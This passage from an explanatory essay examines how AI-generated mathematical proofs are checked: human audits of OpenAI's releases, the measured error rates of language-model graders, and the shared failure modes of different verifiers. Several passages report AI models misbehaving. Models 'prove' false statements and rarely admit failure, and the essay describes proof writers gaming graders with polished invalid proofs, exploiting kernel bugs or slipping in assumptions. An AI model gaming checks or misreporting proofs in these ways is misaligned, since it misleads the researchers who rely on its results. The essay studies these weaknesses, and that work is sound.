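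Hales had meanwhile started the Flyspeck project to formalise the proof. His team finished it in August 2014, using HOL Light and Isabelle, which also checked the calculations that the referees had been unable to verify. The formal proof follows a reorganised version of the argument rather than the text the referees read, so it establishes the conjecture but does not confirm every page of the original. Hales and colleagues had published corrections to the original in 2010.

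### The audit of OpenAI's "Ten Advances"

OpenAI's *Ten Advances*, released on 1 August 2026, came with Lean proofs of its main results. OpenAI said when announcing the proofs that it took responsibility for their correctness. But the repository listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Human review of the 249-page document began only after publication.

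*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined the resulting reports as they stood on 27 August. Of the 23 documents, 18 assessed particular chapters and five dealt with procedure, ethics and method. Every chapter had at least one assessment, but chapters 4, 6 and 9 had only one each. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the 18 assessments did not necessarily come from 18 independent reviewers.

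They sorted possible findings into four kinds: a confirmed error, a gap in a necessary step, an omission that a reader can fill without changing the claim, and incomplete verification. No confirmed error in a main result remained in any of the assessments. This does not mean that the reviewers had verified all ten proofs. One assessment of chapter 1, on sphere packing, recalculated the central constant,

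½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.6044,

but did not derive every analytic estimate again. In chapter 10, the paper calls an optimisation "direct" where a reviewer wanted to see the steps.

The most serious reservation concerns chapter 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture. Two reviewers found no confirmed error, but one recommended minor revision and the other major revision. The reviewer who wanted major revision thought several analytic passages were too compressed to check, including the hypotheses needed for an argument about positivity. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified and do not average the two recommendations, because that would hide the disagreement.

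Chapter 6 shows how a human reviewer can reject a correct step. The chapter deals with players who play n copies of a game at the same time. A lemma uses the condition that, given that the players win every copy in a set D, the average probability of *losing* one of the remaining copies exceeds δ. The paper writes winning copy i as Wᵢ, and losing it as Wᵢ with a bar over it. Software dropped the bar when it extracted the text from the PDF, so the condition seemed to be about winning. An early audit reported an error, and the altered formula did have a counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

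Later research supports some of the conclusions in another way. Chapter 7 gives OpenAI's proof that the closest vector problem, which asks for the lattice point nearest to a given point, is hard to approximate even within a factor of n^(1/400). Song (2026) extended the result to n^(1/8 − ε). An algorithm that achieved the smaller factor would also achieve the larger one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if the two use the same definitions and assumptions. It would then confirm OpenAI's conclusion even if OpenAI's proof contained a mistake. Support for chapter 4 is more limited because Zhou (2026), with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found only one pair of groups that refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture, while OpenAI claims an infinite family.

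The audit is fairly good evidence that reviewers found no obvious flaw, but weaker evidence that none exists. Its two authors organised the reviews and took part in them, including the one of chapter 6, and they used AI to help write and check their article. Lean had already accepted the main theorems, so a false main result was unlikely unless the formal statements were wrong. The human reviews could still add a check of the written arguments, but its depth varied from chapter to chapter.

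### 722 manuscripts at once

Most of OpenAI's October release had no machine-checked proof when it appeared, so many manuscripts relied only on human or AI readers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's repository, about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean formalisation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that formal code accompanied 127 of the 372 solved problems (34 per cent). The two figures may count different things, since one problem can lead to several results.

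*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the three manuscripts withdrawn over a sign error belonged to a group without Lean proofs. Two of them depended on the first, so a reviewer could have checked every line of either one and still accepted a false result by trusting the first paper.

Accounts differ on who noticed the sign error. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae, relaying Scientific American, credits experts without saying whether they worked for the company. So we can't tell from this episode how quickly outside reviewers would have caught the error.

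Reports at the end of November still listed three withdrawals, which left 719 manuscripts, and 14 revisions, but these figures date from October. The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the release. This is a count of known problems and not an error rate, because nobody has reported how many of the other manuscripts an expert has read in full, and because the revisions range from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell University also expects more errors, according to Retraction Watch. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

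Volume is a large part of the problem. Many of the papers are more than 100 pages long, and at a week per paper, one expert would need nearly 14 years to check all 719. *« De la pure folie »* (2026) reports that some academics took almost an hour just to look through the table of contents and the abstracts. It also reports complaints that the Lean code is slow to assess and sometimes inconsistent with the papers.

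The texts vary in readability. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". But Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

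An editor who rejects a paper because it is unreadable may be rejecting a correct theorem. That policy is reasonable when the author can rewrite the paper and resubmit it. But the rejection is weak evidence of whether the proof is valid, and in this case OpenAI has already published the result.

### What experts catch and what they miss

Experts are good at judging things a kernel doesn't check. Lean users found wrong definitions in Meta's textbook formalisations after the company's own checks had passed them. Specialists can also recognise an old result. OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports the reply from Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists those problems. He explained that "open" there means only that he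 knows of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, so an expert's knowledge of the literature can be incomplete.

Recognising existing ideas in a new proof takes closer reading. OpenAI had said that the problems in "Ten Advances" had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that experts who studied the paper found that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper citation. Missing citations would not affect the validity of a Lean proof.

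People also judge whether a correct theorem matters. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in number theory, and only seven seemed relevant to him, according to Infobae. Lean had checked one of the seven. A reviewer who spends a month on a correct but unimportant lemma has less time to check the other six.

Experts do much worse with long stretches of routine work. After dozens of similar calculations, a reader starts to trust the pattern and can easily miss a wrong sign. Gaps are also harder to see in a fluent proof, because a phrase such as "by a similar argument" can stand for a step that the writer has checked or one that does not work. In February 2026 OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of research-level problems. In OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, one of its researchers wrote that the model solved two problems at an early stage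 and "in our estimation" at least three more as training continued. Sienicki and Sienicki recall that OpenAI at first considered one of its attempts likely to be correct, then reassessed it after criticism from experts and other readers.

An author can help reviewers by stating which parts of a proof nobody has checked. Liu (2026) does this in *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps*, for a proof developed over about three days with OpenAI's Codex, then repaired and audited for a day. The theorem is about a process that repeatedly picks two of the n coordinate axes and rotates their plane by a random angle. Liu claims that the number of steps needed to come close to a uniformly random rotation in n dimensions grows like n². The previous upper bound was larger by a factor of log n.

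A reviewer can check half of this theorem in a few minutes. The set of all rotations has dimension N = n(n − 1)/2. After t steps, the result depends on t random angles and a finite choice of planes. If t is less than N, the possible results have total volume zero, so the process cannot yet be close to uniform. The process therefore needs at least N steps, and N grows like n².

The proof of the other half, that a constant multiple of N steps is enough, takes about 80 pages of technical estimates. Liu says he has reviewed the statements, the cited sources, the overall structure and the main reductions, but has not finished checking several technical derivations line by line. AI agents searched for counterexamples, which led to the removal of some false claims, and a collaborator ran two further audits with Claude Opus 5. Liu does not count these AI checks as a substitute for the missing human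 check, and he calls the paper a "preliminary proof report". He promises to record corrections and the progress of the human check in later versions.

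## How often do language models accept invalid proofs?

In published tests, language-model graders accepted between under 1 per cent and about 75 per cent of invalid proofs. Much of this variation comes from the choice of model and instructions, and the graders that accepted the smallest share of invalid proofs also rejected most valid ones. These error rates matter because a language model can read a long manuscript in minutes, so it could seem a natural substitute for the reviewers that OpenAI's October release would need.

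### How a language model grades a proof

In the simplest arrangement, the model reads a problem and a proof, then writes a comment followed by a verdict on whether the proof is correct. Developers try to improve on this by supplying an answer key or marking scheme, asking for a separate judgement of each step, or collecting several verdicts and counting votes.

An answer key only works for problems with a short final answer. We can turn the cubic inequality into one by asking for the smallest value of p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 when x ≥ −1, where the correct answer is 0. A solver might wrongly factorise p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², claim that both factors are nonnegative, find that the product is 0 at x = −1, and also answer 0. A grader that only compares answers would give this solution full marks. Solvers can also reach a right answer by guessing, by extending a pattern from small cases, or by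 making two errors that cancel.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had people check the reasoning behind correct final answers to competition problems. Requiring a valid proof as well as a correct answer lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 8 per cent and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30 per cent, although the two had scored about the same on answers alone.

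A marking scheme divides the marks among the parts of a solution. For the cubic, it might give two marks for the roots, three for the factorisation and two for the signs of the factors, so the false argument should get two out of seven. The scheme directs the grader to the factorisation, but the grader still has to notice that it is wrong.

The evidence that such help works is mixed. Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight graders the official solution along with the proof, and no grader's accuracy changed significantly. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter marking scheme that penalised the use of advanced theorems without derivation. The experts had used only the original scheme, so a grader that followed the stricter one should have agreed with them less. But the marks of their best grader, GPT-5.2 Pro, correlated with the experts' marks almost as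 well as before (0.67 compared with 0.69). Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model largely ignored the extra instructions.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found a case where a marking scheme did help. They report *precision*, the share of accepted proofs that are valid, and *recall*, the share of valid proofs accepted. On 429 competition proofs, their figures imply that a marking scheme cut the share of invalid proofs that Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, accepted from about 40 to 15 per cent. On a different set of 204 proofs, the scheme raised the model's precision only from 22.9 to 24.5 per cent.

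Judging each step separately makes a grader much stricter. Mahdavi and colleagues had the open model gpt-oss-120b divide a proof into steps and judge each one, and they accepted the proof only if every step passed. Compared with judging the whole proof at once, this lowered false acceptance from about 8 to 1 per cent but raised false rejection from 21 to 64 per cent. Even a grader that wrongly objects to only 5 per cent of correct steps would reject about 64 per cent of valid 20-step proofs (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming its errors are independent.

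Majority voting reduces random errors but makes systematic ones more frequent. If a grader misses a certain flaw in 20 per cent of readings, the majority of five independent verdicts misses it only about 6 per cent of the time. If the grader misses it in 80 per cent, the majority misses it about 94 per cent of the time. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached this limit in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, where they collected up to 64 verdicts per proof. Beyond a certain number, extra votes no longer helped them reject more invalid proofs without also rejecting more valid ones.

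### The measured error rates

The studies measure grading errors differently. Dekoninck and colleagues report only accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, report how closely marks from 0 to 7 agree. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors with known point deductions. This method shows which flaws a grader overlooks, although planted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own.

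In the table, "about" marks a rate calculated from other published figures.

| Study | Proofs | Source of truth | Grader | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues, June 2025 | 292, mainly from school competitions | Human judges | GPT-5 (added in a later revision) | Accuracy only: 89.3% | Accuracy only |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, November 2025 | 429 from competitions | Expert marks; 6 out of 7 counts as valid | gpt-oss-120b, whole proof | About 8% | 21% |
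| | The same 429 | The same marks | gpt-oss-120b, step by step | About 1% | 64% |
| | 48 attempts at two hard Olympiad problems | Researchers found critical errors in all 48 | GPT-5 | 15% | No valid proofs |
| Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026 | More than 1,300 at university level | Expert marks; 0.9 out of 1 counts as valid | GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | About 9% |
| | The same proofs | The same marks | DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% |
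| | The same proofs | The same marks | Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | About 2% |
| Ospanov and colleagues, October 2026 | 48 with planted errors | Two human annotators | 20 models | Agreement only: all below the human level | Agreement only |
| Nie and colleagues, October 2026 | Putnam100, from a student competition | Benchmark with known solutions | gpt-oss-120b, votes | 62% | At most 5% |
| | Putnam100 | As above | gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 30% | At most 5% |
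| | FirstProof-Eval, research level | Benchmark with known solutions | gpt-oss-120b, votes | 64% | At most 5% |
| | FirstProof-Eval | As above | gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 42% | At most 5% |

GPT-5.2 Pro's false rejection rate can be calculated from the other QEDBench figures. Experts passed 67.7 per cent of the proofs, so 32.3 per cent were invalid. GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0 per cent of the invalid proofs, or 12.3 per cent of all proofs. It accepted 74.1 per cent of all proofs, so the valid proofs it accepted made up 61.8 per cent of the total. Subtracting this from 67.7 per cent shows that it rejected valid proofs amounting to 5.9 per cent of the total, or about 9 per cent of all valid proofs. As a check, the same calculation for DeepSeek-V3 gives the false rejection rate that Gonzalez and colleagues published.

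Accuracy is much less informative about how often a model accepts invalid proofs. In the Open Proof Corpus, 36 per cent of the test proofs were valid, and GPT-5 got 10.7 per cent of its verdicts wrong. Depending on how many of those errors were false acceptances, it accepted between 0 and 17 per cent of the invalid proofs. A grader that rejected every proof would have been right 64 per cent of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 at 61.4 per cent. Dekoninck and colleagues describe the best models as human-level judges because they compare GPT-5's 89.3 per cent accuracy with a human figure of 90.4 per cent. But the human figure is how often two judges agreed. If the judges erred independently, each was about 95 per cent accurate.

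Graders can also get good scores on this test without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that accepts a proof only if the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle" and the proof contains three hyphens in a row. It was right on 65 per cent of the test proofs. The rule works because language models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote many of the valid proofs often separate sections with hyphens. A small classifier that used only a numerical summary of the text reached 75 per cent and beat Claude Sonnet 4.

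The high rates in QEDBench partly reflect a strict standard. A proof with one small mistake gets 0.75 and counts as invalid, so giving it 0.9 is a false acceptance. The graders also had to give a mark before writing a justification. Gonzalez and colleagues repeated the test with a pass-or-fail question and still found the graders too lenient, so the marking scale alone does not explain the result. Many of the near misses in analysis had subtle gaps, such as confusing pointwise with uniform convergence. Mathematicians themselves disagreed on the calculus argument about 1/x, which has a similar gap.

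An overall rate can also hide opposite errors in different subjects. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick gave marks that were on average 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's marks were on average 0.14 too low, probably because it deducted marks when proofs skipped standard steps in contour integration that experts don't need written out.

The prompt matters almost as much as the model. Mahdavi and colleagues tried three prompts with gpt-oss-120b on the same 429 proofs. A general-purpose prompt gave a false acceptance rate of about 9 per cent and a false rejection rate of 33 per cent. A prompt that required rigorous justification of every step cut false acceptance to about 0.4 per cent but raised false rejection to 74 per cent, so comparing false acceptance rates alone would make the stricter prompt look far better.

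For the planted errors, Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large differences in marks more heavily than small ones. Two human annotators reached 0.76, and none of the 20 models agreed with the human marks that well. The researchers also built a grader in which a model argues for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then rates how fair each argument is, rating the arguments for the marks that look most promising more often. This grader scored 26.4 per cent higher on the same measure than an earlier grading system.

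All the graders in the table are older than the model that wrote OpenAI's October manuscripts, and Nie and colleagues chose weak graders to simulate what happens when problems are too hard for the grader. Newer models may well have lower error rates on the same proofs, but they will also have to grade harder proofs, and error rates in Nie and colleagues' experiment were highest on the research-level set.

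### When valid proofs are rare

When most proofs are invalid, a grader with low error rates can still accept as many invalid proofs as valid ones. Suppose 10 of 100 proofs are valid, and a grader accepts 90 per cent of valid proofs and 10 per cent of invalid ones. It accepts 9 of the 10 valid proofs and 9 of the 90 invalid ones, so half of the 18 accepted proofs are invalid.

In general, if a share v of the proofs is valid, a is the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, the invalid share of the accepted proofs is

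(1 − v)a / [(1 − v)a + v(1 − r)].

On QEDBench, where about two-thirds of the proofs were valid, 17 per cent of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro accepted were invalid. If only a tenth had been valid and the model's error rates had stayed the same, that share would have been 79 per cent. But the error rates would probably change too, because valid proofs are rare mainly on hard problems, where mistakes are harder to see.

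Mahdavi and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B on one set of 204 proofs, few of which were valid. The model accepted nearly all of the valid proofs, but 77 per cent of the proofs it accepted were invalid.

Nie and colleagues turn this into a measure of human work. If people read every proof that the grader accepts, the number they read for each valid one they find is

1 + (1 − v)a / [v(1 − r)].

Their aim is to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while losing at most a fixed share of the valid ones. Their system, OSVerify, separates finding possible errors from judging them:

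1. A model splits the proof into two parts, then splits those parts again, down to a set depth or until a part is too simple to split.
2. It searches the whole proof and every part for possible errors. At this stage it may raise false alarms.
3. A second process, the validator, considers one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof.
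4. Repeated judgements give each proposed error a score, and the proof takes the highest score of any of them. OSVerify rejects the proof if this score reaches a threshold.

For the cubic, the first stage might propose that the argument swaps the multiplicities of the roots and that it never defines p. The validator should confirm the first error and dismiss the second. Judging a particular error is easier than judging a whole proof. On the research-level set, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 at telling good from bad for whole proofs and 0.90 for proposed errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

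Suppose a tenth of the proofs are valid and the grader is allowed to reject 5 per cent of the valid ones. At the Putnam100 rates in the table, people would read 6.8 accepted proofs for each valid one with voting, and 3.8 with OSVerify. Nie and colleagues then trained the validator, which lowered the false acceptance rate to 10 per cent and would reduce the number to 2.0. On the research-level set, people would read 7.1 accepted proofs for each valid one with voting, and 4.6 with the trained system.

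These figures depend on a suitable threshold, which users have to choose using proofs they already know to be valid or invalid. In a new field they may have few such proofs, and a threshold borrowed from elsewhere could reject more than 5 per cent of valid proofs. The figures also depend heavily on the 5 per cent limit itself. When Nie and colleagues allowed no false rejections, the untrained gpt-oss-120b version of OSVerify could not reject any of the invalid Putnam proofs, while the trained version still rejected 86 per cent.

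Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints and report that it found mistakes in every one. It also checked the output of an AI system that proved three conjectures in the Langlands programme, a large research project linking number theory to other fields, and experts confirmed the proofs. These cases show that the method can find real errors in research papers, but they do not give a false acceptance rate, because that would require knowing which errors it missed.

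### Choosing among many attempts

AI systems often produce many attempts at one problem and keep those that the grader accepts. Suppose a system makes 20 attempts, all invalid, and each passes independently with probability 5 per cent. The probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

If the system does this for 100 problems that it cannot solve, it will report about 64 false solutions. To keep the chance of a false solution at 5 per cent per problem, the grader could accept at most about 0.26 per cent of invalid proofs.

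The attempts are rarely independent, because one model tends to repeat the same mistake. If all 20 contained the same flaw and the grader treated them alike, the chance would remain 5 per cent. Real cases fall between that figure and the one for independent attempts.

GPT-5's 15 per cent in the table comes from attempts of this kind. Mahdavi and colleagues had it grade 24 attempts by gpt-oss-120b at each of two hard problems, and it accepted seven of the 48, all of them wrong. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five verdicts eliminated these errors. At a 15 per cent acceptance rate, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of 24 independent attempts passes. GPT-5 was also a much stronger model than gpt-oss-120b.

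Selecting from several proofs improves results when some of them are valid. Dekoninck and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs per problem and then choose one. A single attempt was valid 26 per cent of the time. Choosing by verdict or mark raised this to 36 per cent, and comparing the proofs in pairs raised it to 47 per cent. With verdicts or marks, adding attempts stopped improving the results after about five, but with pairwise comparison the results kept improving.

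Even with the best method, more than half of the chosen proofs were invalid. Comparing proofs in pairs always produces a winner, even when every proof is wrong, so winning is not evidence that a proof is valid unless a separate check follows. Mahdavi and colleagues combined pairwise comparison with a separate check on a problem at the edge of gpt-oss-120b's ability. A knockout tournament narrowed 256 attempts to 16, and 32 verdicts on each of those decided the final choice. The chosen proof was correct half the time, while the simpler method they compared it with never chose a correct one.

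### Training against a grader

A model rewarded whenever a grader accepts its proof may learn to improve its presentation instead of its mathematics. Suppose a grader accepts 2 per cent of plainly written invalid proofs and 60 per cent of polished ones. If a tenth of the invalid proofs are polished, the grader accepts about 8 per cent of all invalid proofs. If training leads the model to polish nine-tenths of them, the same grader accepts about 54 per cent.

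Some graders respond to presentation. In QEDBench, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.17 and 0.16), while GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Mahdavi and colleagues' rule about hyphens and triangles shows that even a trivial feature can predict validity in a collection of proofs, but the feature would no longer predict it once a model learned to imitate that feature.

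These patterns come from fixed sets of proofs, so they show what a model could exploit but not how successfully it would do so. In November 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues knew of no public work that had trained a model to write proofs using a language-model grader to provide the reward. The clearest evidence of exploitation still comes from AlphaEvolve, which exploited numerical scoring programs.

Training the grader raised its precision on one test set but barely changed it on another. Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to reproduce human verdicts from the Open Proof Corpus. On the 204 proofs mentioned above, its precision rose from 22.9 to 54.0 per cent, and it still accepted 95 per cent of the valid proofs. They then tested it on solutions to 19 hard problems, where half the solutions had the right final answer. After training, it accepted about 10 per cent of the solutions with wrong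 answers, down from 44 per cent, but it also accepted only 17 per cent of those with right answers, down from 67 per cent, so its precision rose only from 60.4 to 62.6 per cent.

On these problems, the trained grader was much stricter but hardly better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it learned to detect missing justifications and adjust its standards, without improving its understanding of the mathematics. But some of the new rejections may have been deserved, because bad reasoning can lead to a right answer.

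Nie and colleagues' validator worked better when they trained it on individual errors instead of whole proofs. Under the 5 per cent limit, false acceptance fell from 30 to 10 per cent on the Putnam problems and from 42 to 38 per cent on the research-level set, which was not used in training. It rose from 15 to 17 per cent on a third set. Another copy of the model, with access to the reference answers, had decided which errors in the invalid training proofs were serious, so the validator may have learned some of that copy's mistakes.

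### "Proving" false statements

BrokenMath, a benchmark that Petrov and colleagues published in October 2025, tests for a related weakness, which is that a model asked to prove a false statement may supply a "proof" instead of pointing out the error. For the cubic, one could ask for a proof that p(x) ≥ 0.1 whenever x ≥ −1, although this inequality is false at x = 1.

*Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) reports that the strongest model in that test "proved" false statements roughly 29 per cent of the time. This rate measures proof writing, not grading, so it does not belong in the table above. It is also more than a year old, and several generations of models have appeared since.

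Models also rarely report that they failed to prove a true statement. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found an admission of failure in only 114, all but five of them from o3. A grader therefore cannot rely on the model that wrote a proof to flag it as doubtful.

### A system that can decline to answer

*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, July 2026) presents a system of the same name that either certifies a solution or declines to. One model proposes a solution, and another rewrites it as a list of states, each recording what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate language-model judges check the starting state and each change.

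For the cubic, one change would replace x³ − x² − x + 1 with (x − 1)(x + 1)² and give computation as the reason. The judge would multiply this out, get x³ + x² − x − 1, and reject the step. A later state would have to include the claim that x − 1 is nonnegative, which no justification would support.

On 185 expert-level problems, Theoria certified 105 solutions and declined to certify the other 80. Its precision was 91.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 84.5 to 95.4), so 96 of the certified solutions counted as correct and nine did not. The false acceptance rate is the share of all wrong solutions that were certified, and calculating it would require knowing how many of the 80 declined solutions were wrong.

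The problems come from a benchmark that grades final answers, so a certified solution with a right answer but a faulty derivation would count as correct. Ordinary language-model judges reached similar precision when they accepted the same number of solutions. When a judge objects, Theoria may dismiss the objection as pedantic or repair the solution and try again, and each retry gives a wrong solution another chance to pass. The certificate also applies to the rewritten version, which may not match the original argument, just as a Lean proof may differ from the paper it comes with.

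In a second test, Saldivar and Slivinski measured false acceptance more directly by planting errors in 95 proofs. Theoria's judges missed 5.3 per cent of the flawed proofs, while judges that read each proof as a whole missed 16.8 per cent. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, of which Theoria caught 90.6 per cent and the other judges 62.5 per cent. Theoria also caught every invented citation, while the other judges caught 90 per cent. As Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted, the two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems, because the rewritten format does not make those errors easier to see.

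If the judge of the starting state misses a misreading of the problem, the format cannot reveal it. For example, if the first state says "at least" where the problem says "at most", every later step may be correct, and Theoria will certify the answer to a different question.

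## Do different verifiers make the same mistakes?

A second verifier adds protection only if it rejects the wrong claims that the first one accepts. The six methods usually go wrong in different ways:

| Method | What acceptance establishes | Trusted base | Usual false acceptance | Usual false rejection | Behaviour under optimised output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | The encoded identity, inequality or finite check holds | Encoding, algebra library, hardware | Wrong encoding or library bug | Damaged certificate for a good answer | Hard to exploit, unless the generator knows the test points in advance |
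| Interval methods | The encoded inequality holds on every piece checked | Encoding, rounding, function library, coverage of the domain | Lost outward rounding or a missing piece | Enclosure too wide to decide | Searches exploit scores that only sample points |
| SMT solver | No assignment satisfies the encoded negation | Encoding, plus the solver or its proof checker | Contradictory assumptions or a wrong unsat | Timeout, unknown, or a missing condition in the query | Models slip in assumptions that make every claim pass |
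| Proof assistant | The formal statement follows from the listed axioms | Kernel, statement, definitions, axioms, hardware | Unfaithful statement or kernel bug | True equality that the kernel misses, or a resource limit | Models can find kernel bugs or prove something easier |
| Language-model grader | The model found no serious error | Model, prompt, marking scheme | Subtle gap or hidden assumption | Objection to a step that experts leave out | Polished invalid proofs may pass more often |
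| Human reviewer | The reader found no serious error at the depth of reading | Reader's knowledge, attention and trust in cited work | Slip in a long routine calculation | Correct but unreadable proof | Fluent prose hides weak steps, and volume exhausts readers |

Some entries under false rejection are strictly inconclusive verdicts, but a user who discards an undecided claim loses a correct result all the same.

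Even when two verifiers have different weaknesses, their error rates can be multiplied only if their errors are *independent*, meaning that a false acceptance by one leaves the other's chance of error unchanged. If one verifier accepts 1 per cent of wrong claims and another accepts 2 per cent, and their errors are independent, 0.02 per cent of wrong claims will get past both.

### What the methods share

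A *common-cause failure* is one fault that makes several verifiers fail on the same input. Such a fault is most likely to be in the encoded statement. If an author needs p(x) > 0 but encodes p(x) ≥ 0, all six methods can correctly accept the weaker inequality. If a solver and a proof assistant receive the same contradictory assumptions, both will accept any conclusion.

Separate programs often contain the same code. SageMath, Arb, cvc5 and Lean's kernel all use the arithmetic library GMP, so repeating a SageMath calculation in Lean may run the same multiplication routine twice. The Rust compiler and Clang, a common C++ compiler, both use LLVM to generate machine code, so rewriting a kernel in another language does not necessarily remove a compiler fault. Wang's SymPy and SageMath checks shared some code and a specification. Lean4Lean inherited a bug from the code that its developers ported.

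Verifiers written independently can also share test cases. Two people who separately test the false factorisation of the cubic will probably both try the roots, where the factorisation happens to agree with p.

When one AI model writes a paper, its formal statement and the tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in all three. Models can also influence human verdicts. Several hundred gradings into the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing judges o4-mini's summary of each proof, while also studying o4-mini's own proofs. Judges reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. But if a summary omits a flaw, the judge may also miss it, so later agreement between that judge and a model is weaker evidence that both are right.

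Keeping people apart can also make some errors harder to find. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes how Airbus and Boeing chose differently. Airbus used separately developed software versions in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps them find errors in the requirements. Mathematicians who check a formal statement have a similar choice, since talking to its author may reveal what the theorem was supposed to mean but may also pass on the author's misunderstanding.

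### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers had hoped to get reliable software through *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write a program for the same task, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The predicted gains depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

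Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The decision depended on 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the task with one another.

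Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They recorded a failure if a program crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

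Programs written 3,000 miles apart by programmers with different teachers still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Given how often each program failed, the expected overlap would be 0.3 inputs if their failures were independent.

Some programmers made the same mathematical mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results after rounding. Other programs tested whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle they form. More than one programmer forgot that this angle can be 180 degrees as well as 0. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

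Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that it had measured a casual classroom process with too little testing, on too small a problem, and said UCLA's more disciplined experiments had produced different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments had never tested for independence. Their programs failed on average 0.07 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent in one UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the inputs in that experiment may have been harder. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since found the same dependence in 20 other programs. The reply seems convincing on the main point. The critics could reasonably doubt that failures would overlap to the same extent in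 industry, but they had no data showing that better methods make failures independent.

One of the critics, Mark Joseph, also argued that a voting system produces a wrong output only if the failing programs make similar errors, because different wrong outputs do not form a majority. Verifiers lack this protection, because two verifiers that accept an invalid proof for unrelated reasons still return the same verdict.

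In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three programs that voted on the answer failed about 0.004 per cent of the time, roughly 17 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 400-fold.

### Why separate work does not mean separate failures

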